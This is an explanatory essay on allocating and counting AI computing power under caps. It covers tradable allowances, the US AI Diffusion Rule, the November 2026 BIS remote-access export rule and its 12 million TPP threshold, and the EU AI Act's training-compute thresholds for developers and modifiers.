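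The provider could use more of the cap by promising deployers more computing power than the cap allows. Limits of 10^23 per deployer would add up to twice the cap, but would work as long as most deployers stayed well below them. If too many grew at once, the provider would have to ration again, even though every deployer had kept to its contract.

An extra layer of companies makes a limit easier to break. Suppose the provider serves the same 200 deployers through two hosts, each with 100 deployers and a limit of 5 × 10^24. When one deployer grows to 2 × 10^24, its host's total reaches 5.96 × 10^24 and breaks the limit, even though the other host is using only 4 × 10^24 and the provider's total is still legal. The more often companies subdivide a cap, the more spare room ends up with companies that don't need it, unless the contracts let them move it.

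Measuring use against a cap is also awkward. For a deployer that buys tokens, the host would have to count the FLOP or state the limit as a number of tokens for a particular model. Duties to pass on information are simpler. Under the US rule of November 2026, for example, an exporter shipping chips without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted data-centre use needs authorisation, and that the recipient must follow the government's guidance on checking customers, according to National Law Review. A company can copy such a notice into any number of contracts because, unlike a cap, it doesn't have to be divided among customers.

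Equal contractual limits may be the worst arrangement for a new entrant, because the provider has already promised the whole 10^25, including the fifth that nobody uses. To make room, the provider would have to reduce the existing limits or hold some of the cap in reserve.

### Tradable allowances

Trading lets deployers use the fifth that would otherwise go unused. Suppose each deployer gets allowances for 5 × 10^22 FLOP per quarter and can sell what it doesn't need. The ordinary deployers have 1.99 × 10^24 to spare between them. The growing one needs another 1.95 × 10^24 to reach 2 × 10^24, so it can buy enough if almost all the others sell. It would certainly want an exchange rather than 195 separate negotiations. To reach 2.5 × 10^24, it needs 4.6 × 10^23 more than the others have spare. The price then has to rise until some of them would rather sell allowances than use them, which cuts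 the ordinary deployers' combined use by nearly 6%.

Who profits from a cap therefore depends on who holds the right to use the computing power it allows. If the provider holds that right, the provider can charge more. If the deployers get free allowances, the small ones profit from the large one's growth. If the government sells the allowances, the public gets the money.

Governments can also auction permits, as they do in Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues (2026) in which countries agree to restrain AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that governments in the scenario sell permits to build compute and robots to the highest bidder, companies trade them, and citizens receive the revenue as a dividend. Companies need the permits before they build, so the charge is harder to evade than a tax on chips already in use. But a few owners still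 hold the hardware. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes a limit of fourfold growth per year and a US cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. It predicts that the caps on robots will be the hardest part to negotiate, because a per-person limit would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to basing the caps on how many robots each country already has. Any scheme that allocates compute allowances must also set a starting point.

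Bornstein and Bedi propose the most detailed scheme for companies that run models. It would cover inference for consumers but not training, because they think a cap on development would harm research. Companies above a set level of FLOP would receive annual allowances, which they could trade or save for later years, and would face harsh penalties for using more than they hold. The allowances would be free because Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would otherwise move abroad.

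Their mathematical model treats a company as weighing better performance against cost. If it uses x FLOP at a cost of a each, and k describes how quickly its model improves with more computation, it chooses

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

With allowances trading at a price of b per FLOP, it chooses

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The second number is always smaller. If k is 1 and allowances double the cost of each FLOP, the company uses about 29% less compute. The formula doesn't include the number of free allowances the company received. Free allowances make the company richer but don't change how much compute it uses, because whenever it uses one, it gives up the money it could have made by selling it.

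That result depends on a fixed number of allowances, but the scheme allocates them by a different formula. A company's allocation is its output (the number of FLOP it uses) multiplied by a benchmark for energy per FLOP and an adjustment factor. A company that computes more can therefore expect more allowances later, which weakens its reason to economise. The scheme also doesn't cap compute, because the allowances are for power, and a company that needs less energy per FLOP can perform more FLOP with the same allocation. This rewards energy efficiency, which was one of the scheme's purposes.

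Bornstein and Bedi also expect small companies to earn money by selling spare allowances. Some might, but a company below the participation level gets no allowances to sell, and one that rents its chips has little control over how much energy they use. How the government distributes allowances probably matters more to new entrants. If it bases them on past use, known as grandfathering, a company with no past use gets nothing and has to buy from its established rivals. An auction treats new and established companies alike, though it favours those with the most cash. The government could instead give every company the same baseline and issue credits to those below it. New companies would then receive credits too, but the total could grow without limit as more of them arrived.

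Letting deployers save unused allowances causes a further problem. If 200 deployers each use 4 × 10^22 of their 5 × 10^22 and save the rest, together they can use 1.2 × 10^25 in the next quarter. This is harmless in a policy meant to reduce average energy use, but it is a flaw in a cap meant to keep anyone from assembling an unusually large amount of compute.

### The comparison with emissions trading

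Bornstein and Bedi modelled their scheme on carbon markets, where regulators also had to choose which point in a supply chain to regulate. The EU's original system requires the final emitters, such as power stations and steelworks, to hold allowances. California's system covers large emitters and also requires fuel suppliers to hold allowances for the petrol and diesel they sell, so that drivers don't have to. The EU has designed a second system for road transport and heating that also regulates fuel suppliers.

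Charging the supplier makes sense when there are millions of users and only a few sellers. It also works because a litre of petrol contains a known amount of carbon, so a regulator can calculate emissions from sales. In theory the driver still pays, because the supplier adds the charge to the price.

Cloud providers, like fuel suppliers, are few, but a chip-hour is a less reliable measure than a litre. Thirteen H100s perform 4 × 10^22 FLOP in a quarter at 40% utilisation and 6 × 10^22 at 60%. A bigger difference is the purpose of the limits. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a carbon regulator can ignore how much petrol each driver uses. A regulator worried about dangerous AI projects can't treat 2 × 10^24 FLOP used by one deployer as equivalent to the same amount spread over 50. A cap on providers is a reasonable way to restrain total compute or electricity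 use, but if the concern is what a single customer might do, it should be combined with a threshold for each customer.

Evidence from carbon markets is encouraging for permit trading in general. Bornstein and Bedi cite a 2003 review by the economist Robert Stavins, which found that tradable permits reduced air pollution at low cost, and later research that found grandfathering less effective at encouraging investment in efficient technology. Neither finding shows whether suppliers or final users should hold the permits. Carbon markets also offer little guidance on suppliers that compete with their own customers, as some cloud providers do.

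### Whose compute is it, and which compute counts?

Three or more companies may report the same compute, much as a fuel supplier and a driver could both report the same litre of petrol. If a cloud provider rents chips to a model host that serves the 200 deployers, the provider and the host can each truthfully report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the deployers' own reports can add up to the same amount. A regulator that added all the reports together would get 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the cap, even though the compute actually used was within it.

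Duplicate reports are useful for checking, since a large gap between the host's figure and the provider's suggests a mistake or a lie. For a cap, though, each FLOP needs to count against only one company. The law could count it against the company that owns the chips, or against the last company that rents them as hardware, which in this example is the host. Alternatively, each company could report its total and subtract what it passed on to identified customers. The compute would then count against the deployers, but every company in the chain would have to report on the same basis, and compute used by any customer left off the list would still count against its supplier.

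The choice also affects thresholds. With a reporting level of 10^24 per customer, the cloud provider would report the host every quarter, because the deployers' combined use is well above that level. The provider would not notice when one deployer's use grew to 40 times an equal share, because only the host could see that.

Then there is the question of what to count. Avellar and Grunewald consider cumulative use the relevant measure for thresholds on training, and capacity the relevant one for limits on what a provider may supply. For a company renting out chips, there are three possible figures. Suppose the provider in the example has 3,250 H100s, of which the 200 deployers rent 2,600:

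| What the regulator counts | FLOP in the quarter |
|---|---|
| All available chips, at peak speed | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Rented chips, at peak speed | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Work the chips actually did, at 40% utilisation | 8 × 10^24 |

Only the last is below the cap of 10^25, so a law that left the measure vague would be almost meaningless.

Available compute is the easiest to verify, because an inspector can count chips, and it includes whatever the provider uses itself. But it doesn't show how customers divide the chips, and it counts idle chips against the provider. Rented compute appears on the bills and is easy to assign to customers. Counting it encourages them to use their chips well, because a busy chip uses up no more of the limit than an idle one. Counting actual use discourages this, because a deployer that improves its software and raises its utilisation from 40% to 60% reaches its limit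 a third sooner. Actual use is still the closest to what training thresholds are meant to measure, but it is the hardest to establish. If the provider falls back on a standard assumption of 40%, a deployer running at 60% does 50% more computation than its record shows.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The fullest official attempt to allocate compute was a US export rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It counted chips by their total processing performance (TPP), so it limited the computing power companies and countries could install rather than how they used it. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), combined national quotas, allowances for small buyers and limits on where large operators could put their chips.

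The rule let 18 allies import unlimited chips and set a presumption of refusal for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The allocation capped the total licensed over all three years, and chips exported before 2025 did not count toward it. A country that gave the US security assurances could get up to twice as much (Mondaq, 2025).

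BIS would normally approve licences until a country's allocation ran out and refuse them afterwards. This was in effect first come, first served, so a company that applied late in 2027 might have found nothing left. But the rule did make it harder to reserve chips without a real need, because each application had to include a purchase order and BIS would generally license no more than the order covered.

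Each recipient outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit covered imports from all suppliers combined, and it applied at the level of the ultimate parent company so that a group could not increase its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. Because no exporter would know what the others had shipped, the recipient had to certify that it hadn't reached the limit, then notify BIS when it did. Exporters had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days and give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, roughly 200 H100s. BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's allocation, so these small purchases seem not to have counted.

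Large data-centre operators could apply for approval as "validated end users". Approved operators based in the United States or an allied country could build almost anywhere without further licences, but they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled computing power in the United States and allied countries. They could put no more than 7% in any other country, so they would have needed at least four such countries to use the remaining 25%. American operators also had to keep half of their controlled computing power in the United States. Approved operators from elsewhere received a separate quota for each country, which rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to just over 5 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027.

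Percentage limits favour large operators. An approved operator with a million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in one country, more than that country's basic three-year allocation of 50,000. An approved operator with 100,000 could have placed 7,000. A local start-up without approval would have had to compete for part of the 50,000 or rely on the small buyer's allowance.

The rule avoided double counting by counting each chip against only one limit. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company whose chips, imported under a licence, count against the host country's quota. Once BIS approves the company as an operator, its new chips count against its own quota instead. Under the small buyer's allowance, chips normally counted against their owner's limit, but an owner based in the United States or an allied country could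 count them against the limit of the company that would operate them. Chips counted against different limits could still add up to far more than 790 million TPP in one country.

None of this applied to deployers. Approved operators had to report their chips at each facility twice a year, and the rule restricted their training of the most advanced models for outsiders, but it let them rent out chips for inference and sell access to models. A provider outside the allied countries with 3,250 H100s would have had about 51 million TPP, nearly twice a small buyer's annual allowance. When one of its 200 deployers grew from 13 chips to 650, the provider's installed total would not have changed. If the provider was an approved operator based locally, it would have had to give BIS a list of its customers, but not the amount each one used.

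No one found out how well the allocations worked, because the Commerce Department decided not to enforce the rule. It announced this on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the US Congress's audit office. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in the same document that introduced a threshold for computing power supplied to restricted customers.

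## How do US export rules count computing power rented to restricted customers?

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to count the computing power that foreign data centres supply to Chinese companies, as well as the chips those companies buy. The rule sets a threshold rather than a quota to share out. Once a data centre supplies more than a set capacity to restricted customers, someone in the supply chain needs a US licence.

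The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means it takes effect before the public has commented on it. Its central provision is Section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so BIS may still change the details.

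Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips had been renting them abroad for several years. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips while operators built data centres there to serve China.

### What triggers the licence

Under the rule, a seller that exports advanced chips or servers needs a licence if it knows they are going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million aggregate TPP (total processing performance) "to or for" restricted companies. The same applies to anyone who later sends the hardware on to another country or transfers it within one.

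A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA puts the number of embargoed countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

The location of the customer's parent company therefore matters more than the customer's own location. An Irish start-up with a parent in Hangzhou is restricted, while the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker seems not to be. Jones Day reads the rule as also covering companies located in China, which would include the carmaker's subsidiary, but BIS mentions only headquarters in its own summary.

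BIS applies the rule to data centres "wherever located", so an operator in Japan has the same duty as one in Malaysia. There is probably a large exception for data centres in the United States. The licence requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a country, and the export regulations define the last of these as a change of user or use within a foreign country. A maker's sale of chips to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, so a Chinese company that rents the chips there seems to fall outside the rule. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft on identity checks would have covered such a customer.

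Operators also have to add up capacity across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator gives one Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of two sites, each site supplies 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they supply 15.8 million. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) points out that a distributed cloud can need a licence even if no single building does. Since large clouds routinely move work between sites, many will probably have to count across their whole network. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the capacity that serves restricted customers separate, which would at least make the count easier to check.

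The rule also counts indirect access, such as through a reseller. If an operator leases 2,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller rents 1,000 of them to the Irish start-up, the operator is indirectly supplying 15.8 million TPP to a company with a Chinese parent. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, even though those companies receive only a model and never use the chips.

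US export rules often exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster and Jones Day both report that this exemption doesn't apply here, so putting the chips into a server made elsewhere doesn't exempt them.

BIS excluded "commercial recommender systems", which pick products for shoppers or posts for social-media users, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the exclusion comes with reporting requirements and does not cover systems that incorporate generative models, which produce text or images.

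This exclusion makes the rule harder to apply. For most customers an operator only has to count chips, but for one running a recommender system it has to know what the chips are doing. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 1,500 H100s and uses 1,000 for recommendations and 500 for a chatbot. The retailer's total is 23.7 million TPP, but if BIS subtracts the recommendation chips, it falls to 7.9 million and the operator needs no licence. The operator may also have only the retailer's word that the recommender contains no language model.

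### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

At 15,824 TPP per H100, the threshold works out as

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The 759th H100 takes a data centre over the threshold. A 2025 White House paper quoted in Breaking Defense (2025) used the same conversion, equating the AI Diffusion Rule's small-buyer allowance of 26.9 million TPP to 1,700 H100s, or about 15,800 TPP each. The new threshold is 45% of that allowance, but the allowance limited what one buyer could import each year, while the threshold concerns what restricted customers can use at once. At Bornstein and Bedi's price of $30,000 per chip, 758 H100s would cost about $23 million.

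A limit on capacity also implies a limit on the total work a customer can do. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running for a year perform

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though the two laws count different things and the match may well be a coincidence. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, which the largest models had probably passed by 2025, would take the same chips more than ten years. A restricted customer that relies on one operator and stays below the US threshold therefore can't train a frontier model in a useful amount of time, but it can still train a smaller, fairly capable one.

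The implied limit is looser than the calculation suggests. At 60% utilisation, the annual total rises to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The number format has an even larger effect. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers has the same TPP in both formats. A customer that trains with 8-bit numbers can therefore perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in a year on the same 758 chips, nearly twice the EU threshold. The legal measure doesn't discourage this, though developers don't always use 8-bit numbers throughout because they can make training less stable.

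BIS wants to restrict both the training and running of advanced models, but the threshold is high for a company that only runs them. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters at 40% utilisation, which is optimistic for inference, 758 H100s could process about 1.5 million tokens per second, or 130 billion a day. That is 6.5% of the traffic OpenRouter handles for all its customers. A Chinese-owned insurer that summarises its claims with a language model would be far below the threshold.

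### How the duty travels

Whether a seller needs a licence depends on what it knows about the data centre's customers. A chip seller normally knows very little about them, so BIS expects it to ask. The data centre checks its customers, and the seller has to obtain and keep records of those checks.

The checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country, which is broader than the test for whether a licence is required. A company with an American parent and a Chinese investor holding 30% of its shares is probably not restricted, but the records should still include the investor. When a company has many funds as shareholders, deciding who counts as its ultimate parent may take more work than finding the shareholders' names.

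If a data centre refuses to answer, perhaps because its contracts promise customers confidentiality, Katten reads the law as presuming that the seller knows of a prohibited use. National Law Review and Jones Day treat the refusal less strictly, as a warning sign. Under either reading, the practical advice is to hold the shipment until the data centre answers. Sellers therefore gain little by not asking, and operators have a strong reason to cooperate because they need the chips.

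The weak point is the reseller. In the earlier example, the seller contracts only with the operator, and the operator contracts only with the reseller in Singapore. The operator can truthfully show that it checked the reseller and found Singaporean owners, but that check doesn't cover the reseller's customer, which has the Chinese parent. The seller would also need the reseller's own checks, and the reseller may be unwilling to show a supplier its customer list. The seller can refuse to ship, but only the operator can pressure the reseller directly.

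Morrison Foerster notes that what matters is what the seller knew at the time of the transaction. If a seller makes proper checks in March and the data centre's operator signs a Chinese customer in June, the seller has not knowingly shipped chips for a restricted use. However, it must have warned the operator that such a change would need a licence. From then on, the duty rests with the data centre's owner or operator, or whichever party makes the transfer, even if that party had no part in the original sale.

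Nvidia reportedly also requires operators to earn at least 51% of their business from companies that are not Chinese. This condition measures share of business, while the legal test measures computing power. If revenue is roughly in proportion to chips, an operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers and meet Nvidia's condition while supplying 77.5 million TPP, more than six times the legal threshold. An operator with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to Chinese customers would fail Nvidia's test but supply only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Sellers can easily ask about share of business, and the condition may help keep whole data centres from working mainly for China, but it doesn't replace counting the capacity supplied.

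BIS requires a licence for covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the amount of computing power. It sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted in these countries, so it doesn't rely on customer checks alone. According to Katten, recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, subject to monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved companies. These rules cover chip shipments, so BIS can apply them without knowing who will eventually use the chips. They also restrict local companies that have no Chinese customers. An American operator in Malaysia can use the exemption to import its chips but still needs a licence if it rents more than 12 million TPP to restricted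 customers.

National Law Review reports that BIS can also require a licence for particular items by informing a party that the items present an unacceptable risk. This lets the government act on what it may know about a customer from intelligence that no seller could find in a company register.

### Chips already in the data centre

Much of the hardware that Chinese companies rent was in place before the rule existed. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, or by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. WilmerHale reports that shipments already on their way may proceed under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days, or by 19 December 2026.

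The rule requires an operator to obtain a licence by the deadline, not just apply for one, so an operator that applies in January depends on how quickly BIS decides. BIS will review applications case by case, so it has not committed to approving or refusing them. The comment period ends only four weeks before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to clarify anything in response.

An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand or replace its machines, but less so to one that has all the chips it wants and could keep renting them out for several years. BIS may have chosen this sanction because it can control exports from the United States much more easily than it can inspect or punish a foreign data centre. The wording does not make clear whether an operator would also face the ordinary penalties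 for breaking export rules.

After the transition, a change of use can mean that a lawful data centre needs a licence, even if its hardware stays the same. Suppose a Japanese operator rents a Chinese company 700 H100s, which total 11.1 million TPP. The company asks for another 100, which the operator has idle in the same hall. Adding them would bring the total to 12.7 million, so the operator needs a licence before it accepts the order. The same could happen if a Chinese group acquires a local customer, even if the customer's contract and use stay the same. Operators will have to repeat their ownership checks during a contract, since a check at the start would miss a later acquisition.

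### Buying and renting compared

BIS relaxed its controls on selling chips to China ten months before the remote-access rule. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, and it often limits how fast a model can produce text. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse applications to export these chips from the United States to China or Macau. It now considers applications case by case if they meet several conditions.

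Applicants have to supply lists of remote users, in addition to the limit of 50% of US shipments and the recipient's customer checks. So BIS was already asking who would use the chips remotely, but only for chips it was licensing for China.

The 50% limit rises with shipments to US customers, while the rental threshold is fixed. A maker that ships 100,000 H200s to US customers could ship up to 50,000 to China, subject to licences. Those 50,000 chips would have about 66 times the computing power that a data centre in Japan can rent to a restricted customer without a licence.

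The same rule kept the presumption of refusal for companies with a Chinese parent that want to install these chips outside China and the other restricted countries. Together, the two rules treat a Chinese group quite differently depending on how and where it gets its computing power:

| What the group wants to do with H200s | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Buy them for use in China | Needs a licence; BIS decides case by case if the application meets the conditions |
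| Buy them for its subsidiary in Japan | Needs a licence; BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| Rent up to 12 million TPP from an operator in Japan | No licence under Section 744.24 |
| Rent more than 12 million TPP from an operator in Japan | Supplier or operator needs a licence; BIS decides case by case |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the November rule as bringing remote access further into line with controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The two are now closer, but a Chinese group's Japanese subsidiary still can't expect to buy an H200, although it can rent about 758 of them without anyone applying for a licence.

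There is a reasonable case for treating rental more leniently than sale, because an operator can cut off a customer who rents, while a buyer keeps the chip. Egan and Heim made this argument against banning cloud sales to China. But it only works if someone is monitoring the customer, and the November rule doesn't require reports of how much computing power each customer uses below the threshold.

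### Which customers and which chips count?

BIS has set a precise threshold but hasn't made it entirely clear what computing power operators should count towards it. If an operator rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each company has 6.3 million TPP and together they have 12.7 million. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether it has to add the two amounts together.

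The published descriptions support either counting each customer's computing power separately or combining it across customers. BIS's explanation of the control refers to a significant volume of computing power for "an entity" from a restricted country, which suggests a separate count for each customer. It also refers to significant volumes supplied to "companies", which could mean all of them combined. Law firms differ in the same way, with Katten describing the threshold in terms of a single company and Morrison Foerster in terms of companies. The word "aggregate" doesn't settle the matter, because aggregate TPP is a sum over chips and the term doesn't specify whose chips to include.

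If BIS counts each customer separately, an operator could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, for a total of 111 million TPP, without a licence. It could also skip detailed ownership checks on small customers, as long as it made sure that several of them didn't belong to the same group. If BIS counts customers together, the operator has to know who owns almost every customer, because 100 small Chinese accounts with eight H100s each would exceed the threshold. That would be close to the universal identity check that industry opposed in the 2024 draft. A combined count better fits BIS's aim of keeping large amounts of computing power from China as a whole, while a separate count is better suited to stopping any one company from training an advanced model.

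Neither reading adds up what a customer rents from different operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers, and each provider would see a customer below the threshold. Splitting the chips this way would be awkward for training a single large model, since the chips need fast connections to one another. It matters much less for inference, because separate data centres can handle separate requests. BIS would need reports from all the providers, including those that don't need a licence, to see the total.

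A second difficulty is how to measure "significant volume". Legal 500 equates the phrase with more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which is surely what BIS intends. But the control covers "access to" that capacity, and customers of a large cloud often share a pool of chips. A customer might reserve 300 chips, use 200 on an average day and be allowed up to 1,000 at busy times. Its total is 15.8 million TPP if every chip it may use counts, 4.7 million if only reserved chips count and 3.2 million if only average use counts. The first count best fits the word "access", and an operator that wants to be safe could cap how many chips each restricted customer can reach at once. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how capacity is added up.

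The same problem is harder for model hosts. A host outside the restricted countries might run a language model on 5,000 H100s and sell the output by the token to thousands of deployers. The 12 million TPP threshold is about 15% of its capacity. If Chinese-owned deployers account for 20% of its tokens, the host is using the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s to serve them. Katten's account of customers that "provide models" for restricted companies suggests that this use could count, although the deployers receive only the model's output and never control any computing power. If BIS does count it, the host will have to convert tokens into shares of chips and establish who owns each account. The supplier that sold the 5,000 chips would then need those results too.

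### Can BIS regulate a rental?

For years BIS, which controls US exports, did not regard renting out computing power as an export. The law firm Wiley Rein traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS took a similar view of software that foreign customers could use on an American server but not download. Wiley Rein thinks the new rule narrows the old position considerably without overturning it.

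The government's case is easiest to make for new shipments. Here the control applies to a seller who exports chips knowing that a data centre will use them to serve a restricted company. BIS is putting a condition on the export of a physical product, as export rules already do for other uses, such as weapons programmes. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which seems fair for these transactions.

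This argument is harder to apply to chips already abroad. If the Japanese operator assigns 100 idle chips to a Chinese customer's account, no hardware changes hands. BIS can point to its own definition of a transfer within a country, which includes a change of use. Critics can answer that the operator has supplied only a service. In WilmerHale's view, BIS seems to be claiming wider powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 than it had before, because the rule covers services that non-US companies provide.

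The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access, makes the government's position harder to defend. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought the law needed to change, and the outgoing Congress has described the bill as expanding the agency's authority. A company challenging the rule in court could ask why BIS sought a power it now says it already has. The government could reply that agencies often support laws that confirm powers they already have.

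The Act was still a proposal when WilmerHale wrote about it in mid-November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Passing it would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority, but BIS would still have to explain how to count customers and shared chips.

BIS also claims that large rentals to Chinese companies were already unlawful. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS now interprets those words to cover chips that a data centre uses to provide computing power to such a company. It reportedly applies a 50% test under that older rule, whereas the new threshold is a fixed amount.

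National Law Review mocks this interpretation, saying it surprised companies that had built their business on the opposite view. The 2023 rule didn't expressly mention computing as a service, and in 2025 BIS had said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited China's access to such services. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable".

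The interpretation is most plausible for a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant, because it would be natural to describe those chips as being for that tenant. It is much less plausible for a general cloud with one Chinese customer among hundreds. The 90-day transition is also hard to reconcile with the interpretation, because BIS is inviting companies to apply for permission to continue something that, by BIS's own account, some of them have been doing illegally since 2023. Applying is risky for these companies because it would reveal to BIS what they had been renting out and to whom.

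### Reactions to the rule

The administration may have been divided over the rule. BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. The rule's supporters mainly cite national security. BIS lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the activities that large amounts of rented computing power could support.

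John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He called it an important step and said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. The word "loopholes" fits the common view that renting had been legal better than it fits BIS's claim about the 2023 rule. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) likewise describes earlier controls that covered the chips but left companies in the restricted countries able to rent capacity elsewhere.

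Industry's immediate concern is how to comply. Legal 500 lists questions that an operator now has to answer about each arrangement, including who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is training a model for someone else. Katten also warns those who finance data centres that a lender's security may be worth less if the operator can no longer serve some of its customers or buy more chips. Holland & Knight expects companies throughout the supply chain to prepare for enforcement inquiries, because both parties in Congress are paying more attention to remote access.

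Foreign governments also have a reason to act, because BIS plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures would help show an operator's computing capacity, but BIS would still need the operator's customer records to find out how much of it goes to Chinese companies.

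## How do AI laws divide duties between developers, modifiers and deployers?

The US export rule counts the chips that a data centre makes available to certain customers. AI safety laws in the EU, California and New York count the FLOP used to train a model and place the resulting duties on its developer. The cloud provider that supplied the chips has nothing to report under these safety laws.

### The EU threshold

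The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and the model's "provider" must then notify the authorities. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. "Model provider" is a clearer term because it distinguishes this company from a cloud provider.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository is still the model's provider. A company that pays another company to train a model and then sells the model is also its provider. In that case, the company that has to report the compute may have worse records of it than the company that did the training.

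A model provider must estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run begins. The Act's reasoning is that developers book their computing power in advance, so they can tell whether they will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below 10^25 floating-point operations, the model provider must keep monitoring its compute for as long as the model exists, because any further training it does counts towards the same model. The notification states the total to two significant figures and explains how the model provider estimated it.

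The provider of a model above the threshold has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, but it has to comply while the Commission decides, and its argument can't rely on safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

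Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the 10^25 threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act that summer but left the threshold unchanged.

### When does a modifier become responsible?

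Many companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. The Act doesn't specify when this makes them responsible for the resulting model. According to the European Commission, a modifier becomes a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

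The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. Its guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and 50 companies each fine-tune a copy with 10^23 FLOP, about what 100 H100s perform in a month. A company would become a model provider if its fine-tuning used a third of the original compute, or 10^25 FLOP. Each company uses 1% of that amount, and all 50 together use 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or half of it.

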